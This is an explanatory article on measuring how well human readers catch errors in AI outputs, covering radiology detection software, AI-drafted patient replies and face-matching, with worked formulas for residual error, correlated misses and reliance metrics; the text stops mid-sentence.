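# Assessing the safety of AI outputs that human readers check before use

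## What it means to check an AI output before it is used

Many AI systems produce outputs that a person checks for mistakes before they take effect, such as a marked-up scan, a draft letter, a piece of code, or a possible match between two photographs of a face. Researchers can measure how many of the AI's mistakes people catch and how often people make a correct output wrong. In radiology, they were doing so long before language models arrived.

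In the spring of 2024, a patient of a large Dutch academic hospital who had caught norovirus, a stomach bug, wrote in about a stool sample. A large language model, a program that generates text, drafted a reply for the physician. According to the draft, the virus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks after the symptoms, so it would be best to send the sample after that. The physician instead sent a message that began with sympathy, advised the patient to wait four weeks, and added that a high value on the test (for calprotectin, a marker of bowel inflammation) might be a reason for further cultures. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) print the two texts side by side in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*.

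The language model is the AI, and its draft is the AI output. The physician is the *reader*, a term for anyone who reviews an AI output before it takes effect. It comes from radiologists, who "read" scans. The message that reached the patient is the final result. Harm is anything bad that happens to the patient because of that message. For example, a sample sent too soon might show inflammation that came only from the virus and lead to unnecessary tests. The AI, its screen, the physician and the physician's working conditions make up the *pipeline*, since they all affect what the patient reads.

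It is hard to say whether the draft was wrong, because three weeks is close to four and another physician might have left it unchanged.

### What the reader sees, and when

The Dutch physician saw the patient's message and the AI draft together on the screen before writing anything. Other systems introduce the AI at a different point. The timing matters because a reader who has seen the AI output can no longer form an opinion independently of it.

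The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, describes two ways for radiologists to use software that marks possible abnormalities on scans. In one of them, concurrent reading, the marks are available at any time during the interpretation, according to FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document for makers of such software. When a radiologist opens a mammogram, for example, the software's circles are already on the image or a click away, so the radiologist can use them from the start of the search. FDA lists factors that may change how well the reader does, even within concurrent reading: the size, shape and number of the marks, and the reader's knowledge of what the software looks for.

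With a second-read device the radiologist first reads the scan in the ordinary way and reaches a conclusion. Only then do the marks appear, and the radiologist may revise. This takes longer, but it leaves behind an unaided judgement on every case, which makes it easy to see what the reader changed after looking at the marks. (Some of the change may come simply from having a second look.)

With a finished draft, like the norovirus reply, the physician's job is to judge a text that already looks complete and then approve, edit or discard it, rather than to search for anything. At the Dutch hospital, clinicians could start from the draft or from a blank page, and the software did not let them send a draft straight to the patient. They started from the draft for 58% of 919 messages, but in more than half of those cases they kept less than a tenth of its wording. *A scoping review of studies on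 secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live pilots elsewhere, clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they used. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), an analysis of audit logs from a large New York health system, reports a usage rate of 19.4% among 75 health professionals.

Other readers change much less. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) gave nine eye doctors in India draft answers to common questions about cataract surgery. The doctors edited only 34 of the 144 drafts that they could change directly. The count alone doesn't show whether the drafts were good or the checking was light. But "a doctor reviews every draft" is true both of doctors who discard most of what the AI writes and of doctors who leave three quarters of the drafts unchanged. Sharma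 and colleagues also tried a variant in which the doctors had to type instructions instead of editing the text themselves. The model then rewrote the draft with its changes highlighted, so every correction produced a new AI output to check.

The last arrangement is sorting, where the AI output determines how much human reading a case gets. In a companion guidance of the same date, FDA gives the example of a program that picks out normal MRI scans, which no clinician then reads. The AI output is the final result for those scans, so no reader can catch an error. A hospital could also use sorting to reduce human reading without eliminating it, for example by having one radiologist instead of two read a low-risk scan. FDA left triage devices out of both guidances and advised their makers to contact the agency.

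### Counting right and wrong

To score an AI or a reader, an evaluator needs to know the right answer, usually called the *reference standard*. FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) defines this as the best available representative truth about each case, which may be imperfect. For a shadow on a scan, the reference standard may be a biopsy, a later scan, or the verdict of several clinicians who are not readers in the study.

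No test can confirm that a reply to a patient is right the way a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, asked six radiation oncologists in Boston to answer messages from simulated cancer patients. When the physicians wrote their own replies, their agreement on clinical content averaged a kappa of 0.10, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An evaluator who scores drafts against one physician's opinion should expect another physician to score some of them differently, probably including the norovirus draft.

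Once there is a reference standard, a checker can be evaluated by counting how often its decisions match it. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated checker, built at Stanford, that looks for errors in drafted replies to patients. A language model receives the patient's message, the draft, some of the patient's record and up to five similar exchanges from the archive, and flags possible errors. A physician then labelled 100 of the same drafts for five broad kinds of error, such as faulty clinical reasoning or poor communication. This gives 500 decisions about whether a draft contains a particular kind of error.

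| | Physician found an error | Physician found none |
|---|---|---|
| Checker flagged an error | 47 (true positives) | 32 (false positives) |
| Checker flagged nothing | 26 (false negatives) | 395 (true negatives) |

*Sensitivity* is the share of real errors that the checker flagged (47 out of 73, or 64%). *Specificity* is the share of error-free decisions in which it flagged nothing (395 out of 427, or 93%). The same calculation applies to a study of mammograms, with cancer in place of the error, and to a human reader who checks AI outputs. The reader's miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that get through uncorrected, which equals one minus sensitivity. The false alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the reader flags as wrong, which equals one minus specificity.

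Plain accuracy is a much worse guide. The checker was right in 442 of the 500 decisions (88%), but a useless checker that never flagged anything would have been right in 427 (85%).

How much a reader can trust a flag depends on *prevalence*, which is how often errors occur. In the table, about 15% of the decisions involve a real error, and 59% of the flags are correct. If only 1% did, a checker with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right in about 8% of its flags, and a busy reader might soon stop looking at them. The Stanford researchers drew half of their 100 messages from those in which an automated checker had found an error, so errors are probably more common in the table than in the clinic. This way of sampling also tends to make sensitivity look higher than it is. FDA advises makers of detection software against choosing test cases by the device's own performance.

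Sensitivity and specificity also depend on how suspicious a reader must be before calling a case positive. One radiologist may call patients back for the faintest shadow and another only for an obvious mass, though the two may be equally good at telling cancers from healthy tissue. To separate skill from caution, researchers ask readers to rate their suspicion on a scale, such as 0 to 100, in addition to making the yes-or-no decision. If only ratings above 90 count as positive, there will be few false positives but many missed cancers. Lowering the threshold to 50 raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. The *ROC curve* (short for "receiver operating characteristic") plots sensitivity against one minus specificity for every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that the reader gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one, which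 is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. The Stanford table gives a single point on such a plot, with one minus specificity at 0.07 and sensitivity at 0.64.

The FDA recommends that the main analysis include a summary of the ROC curve alongside sensitivity and specificity, with the latter two calculated from the reader's explicit decision whether to recall the patient. That seems right, because the area under the curve includes thresholds that no clinic would ever use, while the explicit decision determines whether the patient is called back.

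### From an accuracy figure to a safety claim

An evaluator can do this arithmetic for the AI alone (*standalone performance*), the reader alone (*unaided reading*), or both together (*aided reading*). The results are not interchangeable. Under FDA's draft guidance, studies that compare readers with and without the AI are typically the main evidence for imaging software that helps a clinician decide, but standalone performance may get more weight for some other devices.

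Published work on drafted replies often covers only part of this. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) compares drafts from different language models on 51 selected messages, with clinicians as judges, and concludes that human review remains necessary before messages go to patients. The clinicians only rated drafts, so the study did not test whether review makes the messages safe. Sharma and colleagues compared doctors with and without the AI. Other doctors, who did not know how each answer was produced, rated as harmful 14 of the 144 answers that doctors had written from scratch and 7 of the 144 that doctors had produced by editing a draft. The study had no separate arm for AI drafts that no doctor had seen.

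The Boston physicians judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 survey responses, and of death in one. The problem was usually that the draft misjudged how urgent the situation was or failed to convey it. These figures describe drafts before anyone had edited them. The risk to patients depends on the *residual error rate*, the share of final results that are still wrong after the reader has finished. That rate could be far lower than the error rate in the drafts or hardly lower at all.

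A claim about safety has to specify a harm, a setting and a rate that people are prepared to tolerate, so even a residual error rate is not enough on its own. An invented example of such a claim is "When oncologists at this hospital answer portal messages at their usual pace, with this version of the software, fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients whose symptoms need same-day care receive a reply that tells them to wait." By contrast, "93% of drafts are acceptable" doesn't include a harm, a setting or a tolerable rate.

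Naming the harm matters because some errors do more harm than others. In the Stanford table, a failure of tone counts as much as a failure of clinical reasoning, and "lack of empathy" and "message too short" are among the checker's ten most common labels. A pipeline could substantially improve its error rate by fixing those two problems and still miss every emergency it missed before. For radiology software, the FDA asks makers to describe separately how a false mark and a missed abnormality affect the patient. A false mark might, for instance, lead to an extra round of scans.

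The setting matters because the figures are specific to the people and cases that produced them. Six specialists answering simulated patients for a study work under different conditions from clinicians in a busy clinic.

No experiment can determine what failure rate is tolerable. The FDA asks makers to set their criteria for success before the study and to justify them clinically, which at least prevents them from choosing criteria afterwards to fit the result. Demonstrating a low rate also takes a large sample. Supporting a claim of "fewer than 1 in 1,000" with 95% confidence requires about 3,000 relevant cases without a failure. A set of 51 messages with no harmful reply would still be compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%.

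### Where the methods come from

One of the two research traditions behind this topic is the study of pilots and other people who supervise automated systems. Psychologists noticed that crews sometimes followed a wrong automated instruction even when their own instruments contradicted it, or overlooked a problem because no alarm had sounded. Both habits are called *automation bias*, a term that comes from cockpit research.

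The other is computer-aided detection in radiology, which supplied most of the study designs. FDA held expert meetings on such software in 2008 and 2009 and issued its first guidance on testing it in 2012. In 2020 it placed software that analyses mammograms, breast ultrasound, lung nodules on radiographs and dental caries under a rule that, unusually, requires the maker to submit test results showing that the device improves readers' performance, not just that the algorithm performs well on its own.

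This rule is demanding, but it only compares how radiologists perform with and without the device. Suppose a device raises the number of cancers they find from 80 in 100 to 82. They still miss 18. A defender of the rule can fairly reply that the patient would otherwise have had an unaided radiologist. That reply works only if the hospital changes nothing else, so it fails if the hospital buys the software in order to employ fewer radiologists.

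Not every device needs a new study with readers. For some other detection software, such as programs that mark polyps on CT scans of the colon, FDA may accept a direct comparison with a device already on the market, if the new one has higher standalone sensitivity and no more false positives. This assumes that a better algorithm helps readers perform better, which is reasonable, but FDA warns in the same guidance against relying on it too heavily. Two devices with similar sensitivity and false positive rates may mark different structures in the same image, and clinicians may perform differently with one than with the other.

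## How many AI errors get past the reader

A final result can be wrong for two reasons. Either the AI output was wrong and the reader didn't put it right, or the AI output was right and the reader made it wrong. Adding the two together gives the residual error rate, *R*:

*R* = *e*·*m* + (1 − *e*)·*s*

Here *e* is the share of AI outputs that are wrong, and *m* is the share of those that the reader misses, so *e*·*m* is the share of all outputs that are wrong and get past the reader. The AI gets the remaining 1 − *e* right, and *s* is the share of these correct outputs that the reader makes wrong.

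If a reader spots an error in a draft but replaces it with a different error, the result is still wrong, so the case counts towards *m*. Spoiling is usually rarer than false alarms, because a physician who wrongly suspects a correct draft may look up the facts and leave it alone, or rewrite it into another acceptable reply.

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) gives an equation of the same form for the cancers missed by radiologists who read mammograms with detection software. The equation also works for other kinds of error, and an evaluator who cares most about one kind can apply it to that kind alone.

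Suppose an AI produces 10,000 outputs and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. In a separate test without the AI, the reader missed 20% of similar problems. If the reader also misses 20% of the AI's errors, 40 get through. If the reader instead misses 60% after seeing the AI output, 120 get through, three times as many with the same AI and the same reader.

A miss rate that high is not far-fetched. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists check mammograms that a first reader had already marked. The first reader was sometimes an AI and sometimes another radiologist. Their published counts, which pool the two, fit straight into the formula. Of 1,760 first readings, 446 were wrong, so *e* is 25.3%. The second readers left 233 of those wrong (*m* = 52.2%) and spoiled 68 of the 1,314 correct ones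 (*s* = 5.2%). The residual error rate was 17.1%. The second reading clearly helped, but it removed only about a third of the errors. (The researchers used far more cancers than a screening clinic would see, so these rates don't carry over to ordinary practice.)

When the AI is rarely wrong, *s* can matter more than *m*. In the example with 10,000 outputs, a reader who spoils 1% of the right ones adds 98 errors, more than the 40 that slip past a careful reader. Review lowers the total number of errors only if the reader corrects more outputs than they spoil, that is, if *e*(1 − *m*) is larger than (1 − *e*)*s*. With *m* at 60%, the reader corrects 80 errors, so *s* must be below about 0.8%.

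In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024), Mueller, Hancock and colleagues asked participants whether the two photographs in each of 160 pairs showed the same person. Participants had help from face recognition software that was right about every pair, so *e* was zero. The researchers told them that the software had scored over 99.9% on similar tests. The help made participants more accurate, but none of them got every pair right, and they made every remaining error by overruling a right answer. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024) likewise reports that the average person working with such software did worse than the software alone. A hospital or a border agency therefore can't assume that a human check will lower the error rate, though it might still want the review, because wrongly overruling the AI may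 do less harm than letting one of its errors through.

### A better AI can make a worse pipeline

The AI in the earlier example has a 2% error rate, so it makes 200 errors in 10,000 outputs. If the reader misses 30% of them, 60 get through. Suppose the developer then releases a version that makes half as many errors, but the reader misses 70% of them. Now 70 of the 100 errors get through, which is 10 more than before, even though the AI makes fewer errors.

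Part of such a rise in *m* can occur without any change in the reader. With the old version, the reader caught 140 errors, presumably the more obvious ones, and missed 60. If the update fixes 100 of the errors the reader would have caught, the reader's work gets easier, but the 60 missed errors remain. The miss rate rises from 30% to 60%, and patients are no better off. If the reader also becomes even slightly less attentive because errors have become rare, the new pipeline is worse than the old one.

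That 60% is also the break-even point. Leaving *s* aside, the new version improves the pipeline only if *e*₂*m*₂ is smaller than *e*₁*m*₁, which means the miss rate must grow by a smaller factor than the error rate shrinks. If the AI makes half as many errors, the pipeline improves as long as the miss rate less than doubles. (If the reader spoils right outputs at the same rate before and after, the exact condition is that *e*₂(*m*₂ − *s*) is smaller than *e*₁(*m*₁ − *s*), which hardly differs when *s* is small.) Halving the AI's errors always helps if the reader already missed more than half of them, because that miss rate can't double.

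Strigini and colleagues point out that improving the AI cannot get the failure rate below *s* unless the reader changes too. The formula can be rearranged as *R* = *s* + *e*(*m* − *s*), so as *e* approaches zero, *R* approaches *s*.

Their invented example, which uses numbers of a realistic size, shows that a large improvement in the software can barely reduce the share of cancers missed. Nine in ten cancers are easy to see. The reader misses 14% of these when the software marks them and 18% when it doesn't, so the marks make little difference. Cutting the software's misses on easy cancers to a tenth lowers the overall share of missed cancers from 18.9% to 18.7%. The reader misses 40% of the difficult cancers with a mark and 90% without. Cutting the software's misses on these to a tenth instead lowers the overall share from 18.9% to 17.1%, although they are only a tenth of all cancers. A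 developer who wants to help patients should therefore work on the cases where readers depend on the software, even if this hardly improves its standalone score.

### The redundancy argument

Besides treating the reader as a check on the AI, one can treat the AI as a check on a fallible human, which leads to a much more optimistic view of mediocre AI.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) disputes a conclusion drawn from LabSafety Bench, a test of how well AI models identify hazards in scientific laboratories. The test's creators concluded that current models are unsafe to deploy because none exceeded 70% accuracy in finding hazards. Radpour objects that a person in the laboratory is looking for hazards too, and an accident requires both to miss the same one. If the person finds 80% of hazards and the AI finds 70%, together they miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. If a tired person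 on a night shift finds only half of the hazards, the same AI would reduce the share missed from 50% to 15%.

The general point is right. A model that finds 70% of hazards is valuable if those include the ones people overlook, and its standalone score doesn't measure whether they do. But the 6% figure comes from multiplying the person's 20% miss rate by the AI's 30%, which is valid only if the errors are independent. That means the person is as likely to miss a hazard the AI missed as any other. Without that assumption, the two could jointly miss anywhere from 0% to 20% of hazards. At 20%, the AI finds nothing that the person overlooked.

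The formula shows how fragile the gain is. Here *e* is the AI's 30%, *m* is the person's 20%, and *s* is zero because the person acts on everything the AI finds. If *m* is 60% instead, the two together miss 18% of hazards, barely better than the 20% the person misses alone. If the person also dismisses 5% of the hazards the AI correctly points out, the total rises to 21.5%, which is worse than having no AI.

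Radpour acknowledges the condition and says that errors become most dangerous when people defer uncritically to the AI. Radpour expects little correlation between human and AI errors because a language model doesn't get tired, develop tunnel vision or grow used to a risk after months of routine. This is plausible for lapses of attention but much less so for hazards that are hard to recognise, and Radpour doesn't measure the correlation in either case.

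A second check can lose most of its benefit if both checkers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose two checkers each miss a share *p* of the errors. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a paper on AI systems that audit other AI systems, the share they both miss rises linearly with the correlation between their misses, from *p*² when they are independent to *p* when they are perfectly correlated. If each misses 20%, both miss 4% at no correlation, 12% at a correlation of 0.5 and 20% at full correlation. If every pair of checkers has a correlation of 0.5, adding more never makes them worth more than two independent ones.

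Mammography counts from Sossavi and colleagues show how often two real readers miss the same cancer. The study had 95 cancers, each read several times, for a total of 368 double readings with a cancer to find. The first reader missed it in 14.1% of them and the second reader in 12.2%. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed it in about 6 double readings, but both missed it in 32, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. The second reader missed 62% of the cancers that the first reader had missed, and only 4% of those that the first reader had caught.

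Some cancers may be hard for anyone to spot, or the second readers may have looked less closely where the first reader had marked nothing. Because the second readers could see the first reader's marks, the counts can't separate these two explanations.

### Cases that are hard for both

Two checkers can fail on the same cases even if they never see each other's results. Software engineers learned this decades ago, when they tried to get reliable programs by having separate teams write the same one. As Ghanem (2026) recounts in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Knight and Leveson compared 27 independently written programs and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had already explained that this should happen because some inputs are difficult for everybody. The joint failure rate is the product of the two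 checkers' separate failure rates plus the covariance of their failures, which is positive when the same cases tend to be difficult for both.

A passport office can use face-matching software to catch people who apply for a passport under a second name. The software compares each new photograph with all the photographs on file and returns a short list of the most similar faces, and an officer decides whether any of them shows the applicant. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave this task to 24 officers of the Australian Passport Office. Each list contained eight faces from a database of more than a million, and in half of the lists the researchers had inserted an older photograph of the applicant. The officers judged 48.1% of the lists correctly, compared with 47.6% for untrained people and 69.1% for seven specialist examiners.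 Longer employment was not associated with better results among either the officers or the examiners.

Except for the inserted photographs, every face was on the list because the software had scored it as similar to the applicant. In effect, the software had searched a million people for the ones most likely to fool the officer. White and colleagues think this made the task harder. When the applicant wasn't on the list, participants made more errors than in earlier studies, where people had picked the lookalikes from much smaller collections. The studies used different photographs, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

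White and colleagues also proposed halving the software's benchmark score to estimate how well software and officer perform together. This again multiplies rates from separate tests, but here shared difficulty would make the estimate too low. To expose a fraud, the software has to put the right face on the list and the officer has to recognise it. If both find the same faces easy, the matches that reach the list will mostly be easy, and officers should do better on them than on the matches the researchers inserted.

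The software behind the 2015 results is now out of date, but later work suggests that people still struggle with such lists. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, modelled a test on the Italian police system, which returns 50 candidates. Their 180 untrained participants judged 56% to 67% of the lists correctly, depending on the screen layout.

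It is less clear whether people and modern software find the same faces hard. There seems to be some overlap, but it is far from complete. Mueller and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.5 between people's similarity ratings and the software's scores for photographs of the same person. They also cite earlier experiments by Carragher and Hancock, in which people and the algorithm tended to err on the same pairs. But people using the algorithm were equally accurate whether Carragher and Hancock placed its errors on pairs that people found easy or on pairs they found hard. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, a 2023 follow-up to the passport study, reports that human experts and neural networks disagreed about which faces are similar, and that combining their scores statistically was a promising way to raise accuracy.

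AI and human errors are also linked in mammography, though much less strongly than in the Sossavi counts. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, tested two AI models on cancers that two radiologists had missed in routine screening. The models found 83% and 80% of these cancers, compared with 90% and 87% of the cancers that screening had detected, so their miss rates were about 1.6 times as high on the cancers that people had missed. An AI that finds four in five of the cancers missed by two radiologists would be a useful backup. However, the test left out the hardest cases, since a cancer counted as missed only if experts could see it on the old scan in hindsight.

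van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, found that the cancers missed by an AI had a median size of 9 mm and those missed by people 21 mm, which suggests different weaknesses. They studied only 26 cancers, though, and chose them because the AI and at least one reader had disagreed. A cancer that everyone missed couldn't enter the sample, so the study can't show how often that happens.

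### When the AI output changes how the reader looks

The other threat to independence is that the AI's output can influence the reader, though a change in what the reader perceives doesn't always change the decision. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 people to compare a robber's photograph with three candidate faces, none of which was the robber's. Each candidate came with a random confidence score of 98, 90 or 84, which participants were told came from face recognition software. On a seven-point scale, participants gave the face with the highest score an average similarity of 4.2, the middle one 3.6 and the lowest 3.2. The scores changed how alike the faces looked but had no effect on whom participants picked as the robber, since they chose the faces with the highest, middle and lowest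 scores about equally often.

AI errors often get past the reader. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) found that people matched faces less accurately when an on-screen label gave the wrong answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people shown a model's answers to low-confidence questions adopted the wrong answers more often than not. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), however, reviewers of court default judgments caught most of the AI's mistakes.

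Influence and shared difficulty call for different remedies. If a radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's marks, the AI can't influence that first judgement, but a cancer that is nearly invisible to both will still get through. Using an AI whose weaknesses differ from the reader's reduces shared difficulty, but doesn't help a reader who accepts whatever the AI suggests. Ghanem concludes that independence depends on the particular pair of checkers and how they work, so a person who is a good independent check on one system may be a poor one on another.

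### Why separate tests cannot supply the miss rate

An evaluator often knows the AI's standalone accuracy and the reader's unaided accuracy. The first gives *e*, but using the second for *m*, as in the example where 40 errors get through, is a mistake even if the AI has no influence on the reader.

The AI's errors are not a random sample of cases. In the invented example from Strigini and colleagues, the software fails to mark 104 of every 1,000 cancers, of which 63 are easy and 41 difficult. The reader misses 18% of the easy ones and 90% of the difficult ones, or 48 cancers altogether, which is a miss rate of 46%. If the evaluator had instead taken cancers at random, removed any marks, and counted how many the reader missed, nine in ten of the sampled cancers would have been easy and the miss rate would have been 25%.

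Ghanem proposes measuring this gap directly by dividing a checker's miss rate on the AI's own errors by its miss rate on errors from other sources. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. In the example, the ratio is about 1.8.

The unaided figure is still less useful because it leaves out the AI output's influence on the reader. The miss rate also depends on working conditions. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people matching faces relied more on automation when they were short of time. The miss rate may also change with *e* itself, so a rate measured with last year's version of the software may be wrong for this year's. Strigini and colleagues mention that readers might become less attentive as the software improves, but add that mammography software misses so few cancers in practice that readers may not notice any improvement.

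Separate tests do give an upper limit on the first half of the formula. If the AI makes 200 errors in 10,000 outputs, no more than 200 can get past the reader. If that number is already tolerable, the evaluator can ignore *m* and consider only *s*.

Otherwise someone has to watch readers use the actual AI on cases it gets wrong, and a good AI gets few cases wrong. With an error rate of 2%, a study of 500 cases will contain about 10 wrong outputs. If the reader misses 4 of them, the 95% confidence interval for *m* runs from 12% to 74%, which includes both the 20% and the 60% from the first example. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2003) had this problem with the mammography software. Its clinical trial had too little data to estimate how often readers fail when the software is wrong, so they had to run another study.

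## Reliance on AI advice and how it is measured

Suppose a radiologist judges a mammogram normal, sees that the software rates it as suspicious, and recalls the patient. The software has either corrected the radiologist's error or caused one, depending on whether its rating is right. An evaluator who records only the final decision can't tell whether the software changed it.

Measuring the effect of advice requires knowing what the reader would have answered alone, what the AI advised, and what the reader finally decided. The miss rate *m* uses only the last two.

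### Trust is a poor substitute

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Asking readers how far they trust the AI is therefore not a substitute for measuring reliance, although it would be much easier. A bank customer may distrust an adviser and still decide that the advice is the best option available, or trust the adviser in general and turn down a particular recommendation. Likewise, a tired physician with forty messages left to answer may accept drafts from software they dislike.

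*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' answers to a questionnaire about trust and intentions with how often they followed the AI's advice. The correlation was 0.43, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026), who reviewed the field in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, conclude that trust measurements don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately, which means following it when it is right and not when it is wrong.

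### Ways to go wrong with advice

The two habits that make up automation bias produce different kinds of error. Following a wrong suggestion is an *error of commission*. For example, *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted an incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. Overlooking a problem that the AI didn't point out is an *error of omission*. A study that plants only false suggestions tests only for errors of commission.

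*Anchoring* is the tendency to keep later judgements close to whatever one encountered first. The anchor may be the AI's suggestion, so anchoring is one possible cause of automation bias. It may also be the reader's own first impression, which makes the reader slower to accept advice, whether good or bad.

People defer to advice from humans as well as from AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

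### Scoring a doctor who always agrees

Ruth and Tom are hypothetical doctors who each check the same 100 X-rays for a broken wrist. For each X-ray, they write down a first answer, see the AI's answer, and then give a final one. Each doctor gets 70 right alone, and the AI gets 80 right. Ruth tries to judge each of the AI's suggestions on its merits, while Tom always gives the AI's answer as his final one.

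| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | Right (kept own answer) | 4 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong (switched) | 6 | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | Right (switched) | 14 | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong (kept own answer) | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 |

(Neither doctor ever changes an answer that the AI has confirmed, so the table leaves out those two combinations.)

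The *agreement rate* is the share of final answers that match the advice, which is 90% for Ruth and 100% for Tom. A hospital can log it without asking anyone for a first answer, but it is hard to interpret. Ruth's answers matched the AI's on 70 X-rays before she saw any advice. Sánchez adds that clinicians who almost never override an AI may be accepting its output uncritically, but the AI may also be accurate, the cases may be simple, or the workflow may leave no opportunity to disagree.

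The *switch rate* is the share of cases in which a person switches to the AI's answer, counting only cases where their first answer differed from it. The AI disagreed with Ruth on 30 X-rays and she switched on 20 of them, or 67%. Tom switched on all 30. The switch rate doesn't measure whether switching made the answers more accurate. A doctor who switched on exactly the 20 X-rays where the AI was right would also have a rate of 67%, but would end up with 90 right answers instead of Ruth's 78.

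For numerical answers, researchers often use the *weight of advice*, which is how far the reader moves towards the advice as a share of the distance between the two:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

The weight a person gives to advice is the change in their answer divided by the difference between the advice and their first answer. A radiologist who measures a tumour at 20 mm, sees the AI's 30 mm and settles on 25 mm has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A radiologist who adopts the AI's measurement has given it a weight of 1. The weight is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and it does not reflect whether the advice was good.

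Schemmer and colleagues take that into account by splitting the switch rate into two ratios. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the reader switched, counting only those where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Ruth switched in 14 of 20 such cases, or 70%. *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which the reader kept the first answer, counting only cases where that answer was right and the advice was wrong. Ruth did so in 4 of 10, or 40%. Tom scores 100% on the first ratio and 0% on the second. A study that reported only the first would give him a perfect score and miss that he dropped his correct answer every time the advice was wrong.

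The two ratios add up to 100% if a reader's decision to switch has nothing to do with whether the advice is right. This is true of Tom, of a doctor who never listens to the AI, and of one who tosses a coin whenever the AI disagrees. Ruth's ratios add up to 110%. She switched on 70% of the right suggestions and 60% of the wrong ones, so she did only slightly better than the doctor who tosses a coin.

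An explanation can make people follow an AI more without making them any better at judging its advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants whose explanations included examples followed right advice more often than those who saw only which features had influenced the AI, but they resisted wrong advice less often than participants who saw no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2 to 4 percentage points, yet participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of trials with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper warns against taking the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to raise the overall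 share of appropriate decisions.

Neither ratio can replace the miss rate. The AI is wrong on 20 X-rays, and Ruth ends up with a wrong answer on 16 of them, so *m* is 80%. She had also got ten of those 16 wrong by herself. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out of the ratios because, when the reader and the AI give the same answer, nobody can tell whether the reader relied on the AI or on their own judgment. They also think it makes an ethical difference whether the AI's advice caused an error or the reader would have made it anyway, but the effect on the patient is the same. An evaluator needs *m* to know how safe the pipeline is, and the ratios to know what the advice contributed.

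The AI's advice may also affect the cases the ratios leave out. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people examined an AI's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion. Ruth might have taken a second look at some of those ten X-rays if the AI hadn't confirmed her first answer.

### Relying too much or judging badly

Ruth accepted six wrong suggestions, which looks like overreliance, and rejected six right ones, which looks like underreliance. She also did slightly worse than the AI alone, which suggests that she should follow it more. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar contradiction in published experiments. People who do worse than the AI alone seem to rely on it too little, yet they lose most of their points by accepting its wrong advice.

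Guo and colleagues therefore define reliance as the switch rate, and separately measure how well the reader chooses when to switch. For both measures, they compare the reader with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the reader's first answer and the AI's advice, and must pick either that first answer or the AI's.

For Ruth, the calculation starts with a *baseline*, the better of the scores that the doctor and the AI achieve alone, which is 80%. The *benchmark* is the ideal decision-maker's score. It is 90% if the X-rays contain enough information to show which answer is right, because both answers are wrong on the remaining 10 X-rays. The calculation also uses the best score possible at Ruth's switch rate. This is also 90%, because an ideal decision-maker who had to switch on 20 of the 30 disagreements would choose the 20 in which the AI was right.

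The cost of switching too often or too rarely is the *reliance loss*, and the cost of switching on the wrong cases is the *discrimination loss*. Guo and colleagues express both as a fraction of the gap between baseline and benchmark:

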